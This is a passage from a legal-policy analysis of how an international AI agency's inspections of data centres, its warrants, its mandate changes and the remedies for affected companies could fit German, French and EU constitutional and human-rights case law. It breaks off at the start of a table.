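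Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, as enacted (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), gives German authorities the powers in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, including unannounced inspections. Section 11 lets officials enter business premises during usual operating and business hours, and at other times only to prevent urgent dangers to public safety. It names the constitutional right it restricts, as the Basic Law requires, but does not mention a judge. Officials may also inspect systems through a programming interface or another remote connection and bring in outside experts to help with technical work.

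This law would not be enough for an international agency. It covers AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, but does not empower German officials to inspect the training of frontier models. The agency's inspectors might join a visit as outside technical helpers, but they would have no powers of their own. Germany would need another statute that explicitly covers data centres and specifies which records operators must keep and what the agency's staff may do on site. The statute should also define business hours, since data centres run day and night. A reasonable definition would include any hour when the operator has technical staff on site.

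### What the judge would check

EU competition law offers a narrow test that an AI treaty could copy. It comes from a dispute over the European Commission's inspection of Roquette Frères, a French company. On 14 September 1998 French officials asked a judge in Lille to authorise the inspection, attaching little more than the Commission's decision and an earlier judgment. The judge agreed the same day, and the inspection began two days later. The company objected that the judge had seen no evidence against it.

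In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the European Court of Justice held that a national judge must check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor disproportionate, but may not decide whether the inspection is needed. The judge can ask the Commission for a detailed account of its suspicions but cannot demand the evidence in the Commission's file. The court wanted to protect informants and feared delays if several national courts had to read large files before simultaneous raids. Two months later, EU governments wrote the test into Regulation 1/2003, which also requires the judge to check that the Commission's decision is authentic.

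The court said the judge can still refuse if the suspected harm to competition is minimal, the company probably played a very limited part, or the evidence sought is so peripheral that a forced search would be plainly excessive. If the application is incomplete, the judge must ask for clarification before refusing, and an official may answer orally. Allowing oral answers would suit AI inspections well, because a telephone call can fix a gap in the paperwork within minutes.

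For a suspected secret training run, the national authority could submit the agency's signed inspection decision with the following information, adapted from the court's list:

1. The rule that the operator may have broken, such as the duty to report runs above the compute threshold.
2. The operator's suspected role, since the owner of a building may know little about what its customers compute there.
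3. A detailed account of the facts behind the suspicion, without the names of informants.
4. The rooms, records and systems that inspectors want to see, and the powers they may use.
5. The reason for seeking a warrant before the operator has refused entry, such as a risk that staff will delete logs.

Suppose an undeclared warehouse drew 11 megawatts for nine days, enough to run and cool about 8,000 chips, and sales records showed a delivery of about that many. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. A judge could assess this evidence without seeing the intelligence report that led the agency to the warehouse. If the application said only that the agency "has information about unreported activity", the judge should ask for more detail.

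The application must also cover everything the agency plans to look for. In the Deutsche Bahn case, the Commission told its inspectors before the search about a second complaint that the inspection decision did not cover. The inspectors found documents relating to it, and the Court of Justice annulled the two further inspection decisions that followed. If the agency suspects both an unreported run and smuggled chips, it should include both in the application. Inspectors who find an unrelated violation by chance can still use it to start a new inspection.

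### Why a national judge might want more

The Roquette test is narrow because the EU courts review what the national judge may not. A company can challenge the Commission's inspection decision there, and if it wins, the Commission cannot use the documents from the inspection against it. If an AI treaty sets up no outside review of the agency's decisions, a national judge would have good reason to insist on seeing the evidence.

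This disagreement is most likely to arise in France. In December 1983 its Constitutional Council struck down a power for tax officials to search private premises because the law gave judges too small a role. French competition law now requires the judge to check that each application is justified. The Court of Justice could narrow that check for the Commission because EU law binds French courts. A treaty outside EU law could not do so by itself because it ranks below the French constitution. The safest clause would let the judge call for the decisive evidence and read it privately, without showing it to the company before the visit. An informant's name could remain hidden unless the case depended on that person's credibility.

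*Multi-level administration, inspections and fundamental rights* argues that even under the EU model, remedies do not fully meet the Strasbourg standard when two levels of government share an inspection. With an AI agency, a national court might say that it cannot judge whether the agency's suspicion was justified, while an international tribunal says that it cannot judge the conduct of the police. The treaty should state which court reviews each part of an inspection.

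Routine inspections need a different test, because the agency would visit most declared data centres without suspecting a violation. The judge could check that the site is on the declared list, that the agency chose it by a published method such as a random draw, and that the inspectors will only compare the declaration with what they find. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar basis for workplace safety warrants in 1978, letting inspectors rely on a neutral plan instead of evidence against a particular employer. No European court has approved this test for AI, but it addresses the main defect in *Colas*, where officials chose their targets without outside control.

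### Chips, logs, weights and staff

A single warrant for "the data centre and its contents" would combine several different kinds of intrusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what inspectors might need, from chip counts and cameras to code access and staff interviews. The permissions below are inferences from existing case law.

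| What inspectors want | Main rights affected | Probable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and record serial numbers | Respect for business premises | A statute for visits in working hours; a warrant to force entry |
| Read and copy activity logs | Correspondence, trade secrets, personal data of staff and customers | A statute for records the operator must show; a warrant to look for others |
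| Test or copy model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Property and trade secrets | A warrant for testing on site, with separate approval for any copy |
| Question staff | Private life and the right not to incriminate oneself | A statute, with a lawyer present on request |
| Connect remotely | Confidentiality of communications and computer systems | A statute for a connection the operator knows about; a warrant for a secret one |

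Counting chips is the mildest of these measures, but Scher and Thiergart would also install security cameras to show that declared chips stay in the building. The cameras would film employees every day, so a warrant for a single visit could not cover the filming. The implementing law should specify where the cameras may point and how long the agency may keep the recordings.

Logs are more difficult because one server may hold the records of hundreds of customers. In a case brought by the construction company Vinci, French inspectors had a warrant but also took privileged and irrelevant documents. Mondaq's *Dawn raids by French competition watchdog trampled on fundamental rights* explains that companies that cannot stop such a seizure must at least have access to a court that can remove the documents from the file. Mondaq also reports that the Strasbourg court later accepted a broad seizure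 that a French judge had authorised at the drug company Janssen-Cilag. An AI warrant could therefore let inspectors copy the logs broadly, provided the copy stays sealed while the operator identifies privileged or unrelated material. Giving the operator 24 hours to do this would prevent a long argument over every file.

Model weights need the strictest handling because a copy may be worth more than the data centre itself. Inspectors can usually answer their question without taking a copy, by running tests on the operator's machines. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure areas inside a chip that run only code both sides have approved and do not expose the weights to either side, though they warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. They also consider rerunning part of a training job in a data centre that all parties trust. This would move code and perhaps weights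 out of the operator's control, so a judge should approve it separately.

During an inspection, staff can explain what a log entry means or who started a run. EU case law lets the Commission require a company to answer factual questions but not to admit an infringement. In 2021 the Court of Justice also recognised a right to silence for individuals whose answers could expose them to a punitive fine. An engineer might therefore have to say which servers belong to a cluster, but could refuse to say who ordered a false declaration if the answer might lead to a personal penalty.

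Remote access spares the operator an on-site inspection but can reveal much more. In 2008 the German constitutional court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems, and required a judge's order before the state secretly infiltrates one. It is unsettled whether companies can rely fully on that right. An operator-installed, read-only connection that shows power use and when each job starts and ends is far less intrusive than a login that lets inspectors browse the servers. The treaty should require a warrant for any remote access beyond this read-only connection.

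### Who authorises chemical and nuclear inspections

Governments that implement the weapons treaties differ on who authorises inspections. Under the UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a minister authorises an international inspection in a document that identifies the area and the inspection team. Officials go to a justice of the peace when they want to search for evidence of a crime under the Act. In France, the president of the regional court or a delegated judge authorises a challenge inspection of private premises if the occupier has not agreed to it.

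The Euratom Treaty of 1957 names a single judge for all its members to rule when anyone opposes a nuclear inspection by the European Commission. The Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission may itself order the inspection and ask the President to approve it afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

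The British approach is the fastest for an AI agency, but it offers the least protection against a minister acting for political reasons. The Euratom rule has a useful emergency procedure, but its ordinary three-day deadline is too long, because an operator with 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations before it expired. French law would probably require a French judge anyway, and a national judge can give orders that the local police will recognise at once.

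### Delays and refusals

The Roquette warrant took less than a day. If a warrant takes eight hours, 10,000 chips would complete about 12% of the run before the judge issues it, and 100,000 chips would finish the run. Judges can therefore act quickly enough for inspectors to examine a long run in progress, but no ordinary court procedure can reliably authorise an inspection before the shortest runs end.

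The largest avoidable delay would come if a judge referred a legal question to another court before the inspection. The Court of Justice warned in *Roquette Frères* that such a referral could delay an inspection and make it public, so that inspectors might find nothing on later visits. The Court took two years and seven months to answer the French court's question in that case, although the inspection had already taken place. National law should let the AI inspection go ahead on a provisional warrant, with the records sealed until the higher court replies.

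Judges will probably refuse few warrants under the limited test. In the Deutsche Bahn case, Advocate General Nils Wahl, who advised the Court of Justice, thought it very unlikely that a national judge could turn the Commission down. This was his legal assessment rather than a count of applications. If a judge can almost never refuse, the warrant adds hours of delay and little protection. The agency should publish how many warrants it requested, how many requests judges refused, and how long each decision took. A long record without any refusals would be a reason to examine how well judges check the requests.

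### Making warrants faster

Duty judges are the simplest improvement. In 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a judge must be available for search applications every day from six in the morning to nine in the evening, and at night where the need is more than exceptional. Without a night judge, an application that arrives just after nine could wait nine hours, long enough for 10,000 chips to do 13% of the run. Each party could designate one court for AI inspections, keep a judge on call at all hours, and require a decision within six hours. The judge would also need an independent engineer to telephone, because a judge without technical advice could not question the evidence presented by the agency's experts. The six hours must count towards the treaty's access deadline so that the warrant procedure does not extend it.

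For declared data centres, a judge could approve visits in advance. A warrant might cover one named site for six months and allow up to three visits of two days each, without a new application, to count chips and compare logs with declarations. Six months is a sensible limit because the German constitutional court decided in 1997 that a search warrant normally loses its force after that time. The judge cannot know in advance what will be happening at the site on the day of a visit, so inspectors who want to go beyond the routine check, for example to test an unreleased model, should return to the duty judge. An advance warrant would not cover undeclared sites.

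Governments could instead make consent to inspections a condition of a licence to operate a large data centre. Consent carries legal weight. In *Halabi v. France* (2019), the Strasbourg court found a violation because building inspectors had entered a home in the occupier's absence without consent or a judge's authorisation, and there was no effective remedy, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *Home visit to inspect building work in the occupier's absence*. But a company that must agree or close its business has little choice, so a court may doubt its consent. The owner of a data centre also cannot waive the rights of the customers who rent its servers.

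The licence condition is more defensible if it requires operators to cooperate without authorising force. An operator that refuses entry would lose its licence or pay a fine, but the national authority would still need a warrant to force entry. Operators should use their customer contracts to warn customers about inspections and explain how their data will be protected. Together, the licence condition and an advance warrant would cover nearly all routine visits to declared sites.

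Preservation orders are the best way to protect evidence during the hours it still takes to obtain a warrant. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime already requires its parties to be able to order the rapid preservation of computer data for up to 90 days, with the option of renewal. The data stays with its holder, so the intrusion is small. An AI treaty could say: "At the agency's request, the national authority shall order the operator within one hour to preserve specified records for 90 days. Nobody may inspect them under this order without the operator's consent or a judge's authorisation."

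The amount of data to be stored is manageable if the order is specific. If each of 10,000 chips produces a kilobyte of log data per second, the logs come to 864 gigabytes a day, or about 78 terabytes over 90 days. A saved copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte if it includes the data needed to resume training. Keeping daily copies for 90 days would add 90 terabytes, while hourly copies would add more than 2,000. The order should therefore require daily copies unless the agency explains why it needs them more often.

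A preservation order alerts the operator to the inspectors' interest, and a dishonest operator may immediately delete everything. Delivering the order when inspectors arrive and storing tamper-evident records off site would both reduce that risk. Deletion after the order would itself be a violation and would support an adverse inference against a state that tolerated it. The order also does not stop the chips, so if the danger lies in finishing the model, the national authority must impose a provisional halt while the judge considers the warrant.

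## Requiring parliamentary approval to expand the mandate

An AI treaty will describe the industry as its drafters knew it. Once companies train models in ways nobody foresaw, the agency will want a lower threshold, access to other kinds of sites, or a new power. German and French courts let governments agree to some of these changes without going back to parliament. Broadly, a government may apply the mandate that parliament approved, but it needs new consent to enlarge it. It is difficult to distinguish applying the mandate from enlarging it, and to do so quickly enough to keep up with AI.

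### How far a treaty can develop without a vote

In April 1999 NATO's leaders approved a new Strategic Concept in Washington. It covered crisis operations outside the alliance's territory, like those in the Balkans, as well as collective defence. The German government agreed to it without asking the Bundestag for formal consent. The PDS, a left-wing party, sued, and in November 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected its case.

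The judges accepted that crisis operations were an important expansion of NATO's tasks that the treaty did not imply. They still treated the concept as a further development of the treaty, not an amendment. The concept had no ratification clause, and most of it described threats and intentions in general terms. It did not oblige any member to join a crisis operation, because governments would decide case by case, by consensus and under their own constitutions. The court would have found an amendment only if the concept had clearly contradicted the treaty or extended it.

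The government may not go beyond the act approving the treaty, but the Federal Constitutional Court will find a breach only if a change infringes the treaty's "essential structural decisions". A security alliance must also continue to serve peace. The judges admitted that small steps could gradually change what a treaty means, but they thought the Bundestag could defend itself because it can question ministers, controls the budget and must approve each deployment of German troops. In 2007 the court rejected a similar complaint about NATO's mission in Afghanistan.

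An AI agency could rely on these rulings when it publishes new test methods or advises states on emerging risks. They are much weaker support for lowering a compute threshold, because a lower threshold immediately creates duties for companies and the Bundestag would have no later vote comparable to its vote on each troop deployment.

Parliament doesn't have to approve every change, however. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) state that extending the Bundestag's treaty role beyond what the constitution provides would encroach on the executive. A German court is unlikely to require a vote each time the agency adds a new chip to its reporting form.

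### When a simplified change needs a law

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was stricter in its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, which contained several shortcuts for changing the EU treaties. One of these, the simplified revision procedure, let heads of government rewrite any of 172 articles on internal policies if the changes gave the EU no new powers and each state approved them. The court held that Germany's approval always requires a law, because parliament could hardly predict what the changes would be.

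Other shortcuts, called bridging clauses, let governments replace unanimity with majority voting, which would remove Germany's veto. Under the general clause, any national parliament could block such a switch by objecting within six months. The court held that this right to object could not replace ratification and again required a law. For special clauses confined to well-defined subjects, it accepted a simple parliamentary decision, but parliament had to approve the switch explicitly, not just let the deadline pass.

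The closest parallel to an AI treaty is in EU criminal law. The Lisbon Treaty lets EU governments add to a list of serious cross-border crimes "on the basis of developments in crime". According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), each addition in effect gives the EU more power, so Germany must pass a law every time. A clause letting the agency add types of site "on the basis of developments in technology" would expand the agency's power in much the same way.

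Germany put these rules into an Integration Responsibility Act. According to the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die Wahrnehmung der Integrationsverantwortung des Bundestages und des Bundesrates* (2009), it took effect on 25 September 2009, less than three months after the judgment. For each shortcut, according to an English version in the Bundestag archive, the act specifies whether parliament must pass a law or may simply adopt a decision. Without that approval, Germany's representative must vote no and may not abstain. The government has two weeks after forwarding a proposal to explain its effects, or less if the matter is urgent.

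The act covers only the EU, so the Bundestag would need to pass a similar law alongside the act approving the AI treaty. Even if the Lisbon rules did not apply to a worldwide agency, a government that followed them would leave a complainant fewer grounds for a challenge.

In November 2004 the French Constitutional Council reached a similar result on the EU's draft constitution, from which the Lisbon Treaty took its shortcuts. It accepted simplified revision of internal policies because each change would still need national approval, which in France requires a law. It objected to bridging clauses in matters inherent in national sovereignty because a change made under one would need no French ratification, so nobody could refer the change to the Council.

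The Council also held that France had to amend its constitution before its parliament could use the new right to block a bridging decision. Giving national parliaments a direct veto could therefore make the treaty harder for France to ratify. It would be safer to give the state the right to object and let each country decide how its parliament controls the government's choice.

### Committees that amend annexes

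The sample treaty keeps its most important numbers in annexes, and negotiators will want a committee to update them. CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, has a committee of EU and Canadian representatives that may amend most of its protocols and annexes, which make up the largest part of the text. The parties "may approve" an amendment under their own procedures, but CETA does not make clear whether they must. *Delegation to Treaty Bodies in EU Agreements* points out that the EU could use a simplified procedure, without ratification or any role for a parliament.

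More than 190,000 people challenged CETA in Germany. On 13 October 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) refused to stop the agreement from applying provisionally, but it had doubts about CETA's joint committee, where Germany had no seat of its own. Other EU governments could also outvote Germany, because the EU's position is normally settled by qualified majority. The judges thought that decisions affecting national powers would probably have enough democratic legitimacy only if Germany approved them. They suggested that EU governments adopt the EU's positions in the committee unanimously, and noted that Germany could end provisional application as a last resort.

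EU governments then recorded that they would agree positions in the committee by common accord, which gave Germany a veto. The European Commission also promised not to propose amendments for the time being. In February 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) found that these assurances removed the danger during provisional application. It repeated its doubts about the committee but did not resolve them. Krajewski (2022), in *Vorläufig teilweise verfassungskonform*, remarks that the judges wrote only 29 paragraphs on the merits, almost five and a half years after the hearing.

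It therefore remains uncertain whether a committee may change an annex against Germany's wishes. The AI treaty should give each party a seat on the committee and say "must approve" wherever approval is required. It should also bar the committee from changing certain annexes, as CETA does for its annexes on investment and financial services. The cap on each party's financial duties should be protected in the same way.

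### Three kinds of change

The rulings suggest a different procedure for each kind of change. In the table, the agency may move the threshold anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, the adjustable range proposed earlier.

| Change | Example | Procedure | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical update inside a fixed range | Lowering the threshold from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ operations | Notice to every party, with a right to object. No parliamentary vote | 90 days |
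| New threshold or type of site | Setting the threshold at 3 × 10²², or inspecting warehouses that store AI chips | An express vote in each parliament. The change binds only parties that accept it | 6 to 12 months |
| New power | Letting the agency order the deletion of a model | Full ratification, with the majority that each constitution requires | 18 months or more |

Notice is enough for a technical update because parliament accepted the whole range of such updates when it approved the treaty. The government should still forward each notice to parliament, which can then press the government to object.

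A new threshold and a new type of site may require different kinds of parliamentary vote. Suppose the original treaty allows the threshold to be lowered to as little as 10²² operations, but only by parliaments. A decision of the Bundestag might then be enough to set it at 3 × 10²², because the act approving the treaty already described how far the threshold could fall. Adding chip warehouses is more like lengthening the list of crimes, so Germany should pass a law to do it. France would probably need one too, because inspections impose duties that French statutes normally govern.

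A new power always needs ratification, even if the agency would rarely use it. It may also raise the parliamentary majority required. If Denmark approved a treaty as a promise to regulate its own companies, expanding the mandate to let the agency give those companies orders directly could require a five-sixths majority in parliament.

If the agency could choose which procedure applies by labelling its own proposal a "technical update", it would be deciding the extent of its own powers, which the German court forbids. The treaty could let any party insist, within 30 days, on the slower procedure for itself. If a party's claim seemed insincere, an independent panel could review it afterwards, but the change should not bind that party during the review.

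A party's objection could either block an update for everyone or exempt only that party. If it blocks the update, one government can protect its leading company from a rule that all the others want. If it exempts only the objector, companies may move their training to its territory. Exemption is better for an agency with many members, provided the treaty lets the others restrict chip exports to a state that opts out.

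### How long existing procedures take

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fast track for administrative and technical changes to its annexes, including the lists of controlled chemicals. The organisation's director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation, and all members then have 90 days to object. If no member objects, the change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces its approval. These periods add up to 420 days, or about 14 months, if they run one after another.

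A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the members. In October 2018, after the poisonings in Salisbury that March, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to the list. The conference approved the addition in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal. The fast track excludes the rules on challenge inspections, so members can change those only by a full amendment. An AI treaty could protect its challenge inspection rules in the same way.

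Amendments to the International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to disease outbreaks, generally take effect for a state unless it opts out. Members of the World Health Organization adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and the organisation notified them on 19 September. They then had ten months to reject the changes or enter reservations. A written answer published by the UK Parliament gives the British deadline as 19 July 2025. For most states that stayed silent, the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025.

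The United States rejected the WHO's amendments to global health rules on 18 July, one day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Italy also rejected the amendments. Austria objected because its parliament had not finished considering them, and a government can later withdraw such an objection.

An opt-out therefore gives parliaments a deadline but doesn't remove the need for a vote. If the agency used an opt-out procedure to add chip warehouses to its mandate, a German government following the Lisbon rules would have to object if the Bundestag hadn't approved the change by the deadline. The change could still take effect on time elsewhere, which is the procedure's main advantage over one that requires every member to approve first.

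### What a delay means for AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) during a delay of n months.

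| Procedure | Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with a right to object | 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
| Health regulations, from notification | 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| Chemical weapons annex, without an objection | 420 days | 3.8 | 14-fold |
| Full ratification | 18 months | 5 | 32-fold |

The best public models now reach task lengths of about 27 hours. If the trend held, they would reach about 48 hours by the end of a 90-day objection period and 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work, after an 18-month ratification. A court case like the ones over the Unified Patent Court could make the delay much longer.

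The trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% error either way, growth over 18 months would be between 23-fold and 47-fold. The time horizons were much less certain, and one systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

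A 32-fold longer time horizon does not make a model 32 times as dangerous. The horizon is the length of task at which a model still fails half the time, and the tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on work that needs judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The harm a model can do also depends on its safeguards and on who has access to it.

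The measure does matter for certain risks. A model that can work alone for weeks could finish a long cyberattack that an earlier model would have abandoned. A capability test built on tasks that take a few hours might also stop distinguishing between models well before parliaments approved a replacement.

Compute thresholds go out of date more slowly. At the eight-month halving time used earlier, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls almost fivefold over 18 months, and by about a fifth over 90 days. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would be about five times too high after a full ratification, a serious gap but far smaller than the 32-fold figure. The agency could close this gap without a vote because it falls within the agency's tenfold range. Parliaments need the faster procedures mostly for new types of site and for capability tests.

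### Thresholds that tighten on a schedule

Parliaments could approve future threshold reductions in advance. For example, the treaty might set the threshold at 10²⁴ operations on signature and halve it every eight months until it reaches 10²³. The threshold would be about 2.1 × 10²³ after 18 months and would reach the floor after about 27 months. The schedule would keep running during ratification, so the treaty would not be out of date when it entered into force.

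This is probably the easiest repair to defend, because members of parliament can read every future figure before they vote. The risk is that a company or university will later complain that the rule has become disproportionate. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a laboratory with 64 chips could reach 10²³ operations in about 45 days. If algorithmic progress had slowed by then, the laboratory might have to report a model that posed no unusual danger. The treaty should therefore let the agency postpone a reduction, but never bring one forward outside its normal range.

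Some drafters may prefer to tie the reductions to measured progress, for instance by lowering the threshold once METR's time horizon passes 100 hours. A court could object that a private organisation would then decide when new legal duties begin, using a method it can revise. The date would also be unreliable, because an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon would shift it by more than four months in either direction.

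### Emergency measures that lapse

Suppose inspectors learn that companies are training large models on chips in cargo ships, which the treaty does not cover. Parliamentary approval to inspect a new type of site could take a year. An emergency clause could read: "By a three-quarters majority, the agency's board may extend an existing inspection power to a specified new type of site for 60 days. The measure then lapses in every party whose parliament has not confirmed it. The board may not repeat it on the same facts."

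German law already allows something similar for troop deployments. When danger is imminent, the government may deploy troops first and ask the Bundestag for approval immediately afterwards, but it must withdraw them if the Bundestag refuses. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnote to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008), parliament must approve a deployment if there is a concrete expectation of armed conflict, and courts may fully review whether that expectation existed. They might review a claimed AI emergency just as thoroughly.

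But Germany's own government takes the urgent decision about its troops, whereas the agency's board could act even if Germany voted against it. The clause would be safer if each government could decline to apply the measure on its territory until its parliament voted. The government of the state where the ships are docked could then protect their owner. In France, the measure would also need a basis in an existing statute, because a board decision could not by itself give officials the right to board private ships.

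The Danish requirement for a specified mandate causes another difficulty, because the phrase "a specified new type of site" limits the power and the time but leaves the choice of site to the board. A more cautious version would cover only "places where a person operates more than 1,000 AI chips". That would include the ships but would not cover training methods that use ordinary home computers.

Emergency stop orders would be harder to justify than inspections. A 60-day halt could prevent a company with 10,000 chips from doing about 20 runs of 10²⁴ operations before parliament had voted. If parliament then refused approval, the order would end, but the company could not recover the lost time. The emergency clause should therefore cover only inspections and the preservation of records, and stop orders should require powers that parliament has already approved.

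### A standing parliamentary committee

The Bundestag's summer break lasts about two months, so sixty days may pass while parliament is on holiday. A standing committee could meet within days, receive secret evidence and question the agency's experts. Denmark shows that this can work, as its government seeks a mandate from parliament's European Affairs Committee before important votes in Brussels.

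Parliamentary committees can easily handle the 90-day notices. They could review each proposed update and tell the government whether to object, while the full parliament kept the right to take over the matter. Committee members would also build up technical knowledge that most members of parliament have no time to acquire.

Approving an expansion of the mandate is harder. In February 2012 the German constitutional court largely rejected a plan to let a panel of nine members of parliament take urgent and confidential decisions on the euro rescue fund. The panel would have excluded the other members from decisions about the budget. The court allowed an exception for buying government bonds on the market, because the purchases could fail if anyone learned of them in advance.

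An AI committee could use the same reasoning to secretly approve a surprise inspection of the ships. But it could not use secrecy to justify permanently adding ships to the treaty, because companies must know about a rule before they can follow it. The committee's membership should reflect the parties' strength in the Bundestag, and its approval should expire unless the full chamber confirms it at the next sitting.

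In France, a parliamentary committee cannot pass the law that Article 53 requires. Its support could reassure a government that wants to accept a technical update, but the government would still need parliament to pass a bill before adding a new type of site.

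## Providing remedies for companies and individuals

Parliaments can decide which powers the agency receives, but they cannot correct a mistake in an individual case. If the agency overestimates how much computation a company has used and has the training run halted, the company needs a court that can examine the agency's decision. It may not find one, because treaties usually make international organisations immune from national courts to prevent governments from interfering with their work through their own judges. The company can still sue the national authority that signed the order, but the evidence will probably be in the agency's files, which a national court cannot compel an immune organisation to produce.

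European courts generally accept this immunity if the people affected have another effective way to protect their rights. The treaty has to provide it.

### What can replace a national court

The German requirement of equivalent protection grew out of a dispute about European Community law. In 1974 the Federal Constitutional Court announced that it would check Community law against German fundamental rights for as long as the Community lacked adequate protection of its own. In 1986 it suspended these checks for as long as the Community, and especially its Court of Justice, generally ensured protection "substantially similar" to what the Basic Law unconditionally requires. Because protection only has to be equivalent in general, one judgment that falls short does not bring German review back.

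Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already applied a tolerant standard to a body outside the Community in *Eurocontrol I* (1981). Several air tourism companies had objected to Eurocontrol's air traffic charges and to having to contest them in Belgium. The court held that legal protection against an international body need not equal the German system in every respect. If it had to, other states would rarely agree, and Germany could hardly join such bodies. The court also refused to make German courts a backup when the foreign remedy proves inadequate.

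That ruling helps a drafter choose where companies must sue, but it offers less support for a stop order that takes effect immediately. Eurocontrol had to go to court to collect its money, so an airline could withhold payment until a judge had ruled, whereas a company under a stop order would lose money from the first hour its chips were idle.

The standard has since become more demanding. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2022* (2022), the judges dismissed five complaints about the European Patent Office's appeal boards, which decide disputes over whether the office should grant a patent. The oldest complaint concerned a decision from September 2010. The judges held that nobody can challenge an international body's acts directly by constitutional complaint, but a complainant can argue that the German government and parliament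 have failed to ensure that the body meets a minimum standard of legal protection.

Under that standard, an independent tribunal must be able to review both the facts and the law. It must hear the parties, let them choose their lawyers and provide effective sanctions when the agency violates their rights. A single level of appeal is enough. A structural defect could invalidate Germany's approval act even years after ratification, though a few wrong decisions would not. The German government and parliament must therefore keep monitoring the agency and, if necessary, seek an amendment to the treaty.

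A company gets stronger legal protection when a German official, rather than the agency, signs the order. The Basic Law guarantees full access to the courts against German public authority, and *Eurocontrol I* excluded only the international body's own acts from that guarantee. National execution therefore solves part of the remedy problem, but it still leaves companies with no court to hear complaints about the agency's evidence, its inspectors' conduct or any leaks.

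The European Court of Human Rights considered the immunity of international organisations in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* in 1999. Two contract workers at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt had asked a German labour court to recognise them as agency employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the labour courts dismissed the case. According to the judgment on BAILII, a legal database, the European court accepted that immunity legitimately protects international organisations from interference by individual governments. But states remain responsible for human rights when they hand tasks to an international body, so the court asked whether the workers had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. It found no violation because they could have gone to the space agency's independent appeals board or claimed damages from the firms that had hired them out.

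An AI company would have neither option unless the treaty created one. The drafter could also copy a rule from the space agency's convention, which requires the agency's council to waive immunity whenever relying on it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency. This rule would be a useful addition, but it cannot replace a tribunal because the organisation would be deciding on its own immunity.

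In *CC Judgment 238/2014* (2014), the Italian Constitutional Court refused to apply an International Court of Justice ruling that protected Germany from lawsuits by victims of Nazi war crimes. The court called access to a court a supreme principle of the constitution, though one that a public interest can justify limiting. Here, it found, immunity meant the "absolute sacrifice" of that principle, and the victims had no other remedy.

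The case concerned atrocities and the immunity of a state, so it applies to a halted training run only by analogy. An Italian court would probably tolerate much more when the loss is commercial. Italy's response to the case is more useful to a drafter. It set up a compensation fund and ended the proceedings to seize German property. The Constitutional Court accepted this in 2023 because it considered the fund's protection equivalent to enforcement and even more effective, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre explains. Italy's Supreme Court later ruled in favour of foreign victims whom the law had excluded from the fund, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. An AI agency's compensation scheme must therefore be open to every company it can harm, including foreign ones.

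### What a tribunal outside the EU may decide

In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism. The EU froze his assets by regulation without telling him what the evidence against him was. On 3 September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, even though the EU was only carrying out a UN decision. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months to let the EU correct the procedure.

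*Kadi* suggests that if the EU's AI Office acted on an agency instruction, the EU courts would review the Office's decision in full. The Office could not defend itself by saying that the agency had left it no choice. It would need enough of the agency's evidence to justify the decision in court, so the treaty must oblige the agency to supply that evidence.

In Opinion 1/17 of April 2019, the Court of Justice limited what an outside tribunal may do to EU law. It approved the investment tribunals in the CETA trade agreement because their powers were narrow. They interpret the agreement and treat EU law only as a fact, following the meaning EU courts give it. They can award damages but cannot annul an EU measure. They also cannot decide whether the EU or a member state is responsible for a measure, or question the level of public protection the EU has chosen.

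An AI tribunal could annul the agency's own decisions without exceeding these limits. It should not rule on what the AI Act means, or award a company damages because the EU's safety rules are stricter than the treaty's. It would also have to decline disputes between two EU members about matters covered by EU law, because the EU treaties reserve them for the Court of Justice.

The table divides the work so that each court reviews the acts of its own officials.

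| Act | Who reviews it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
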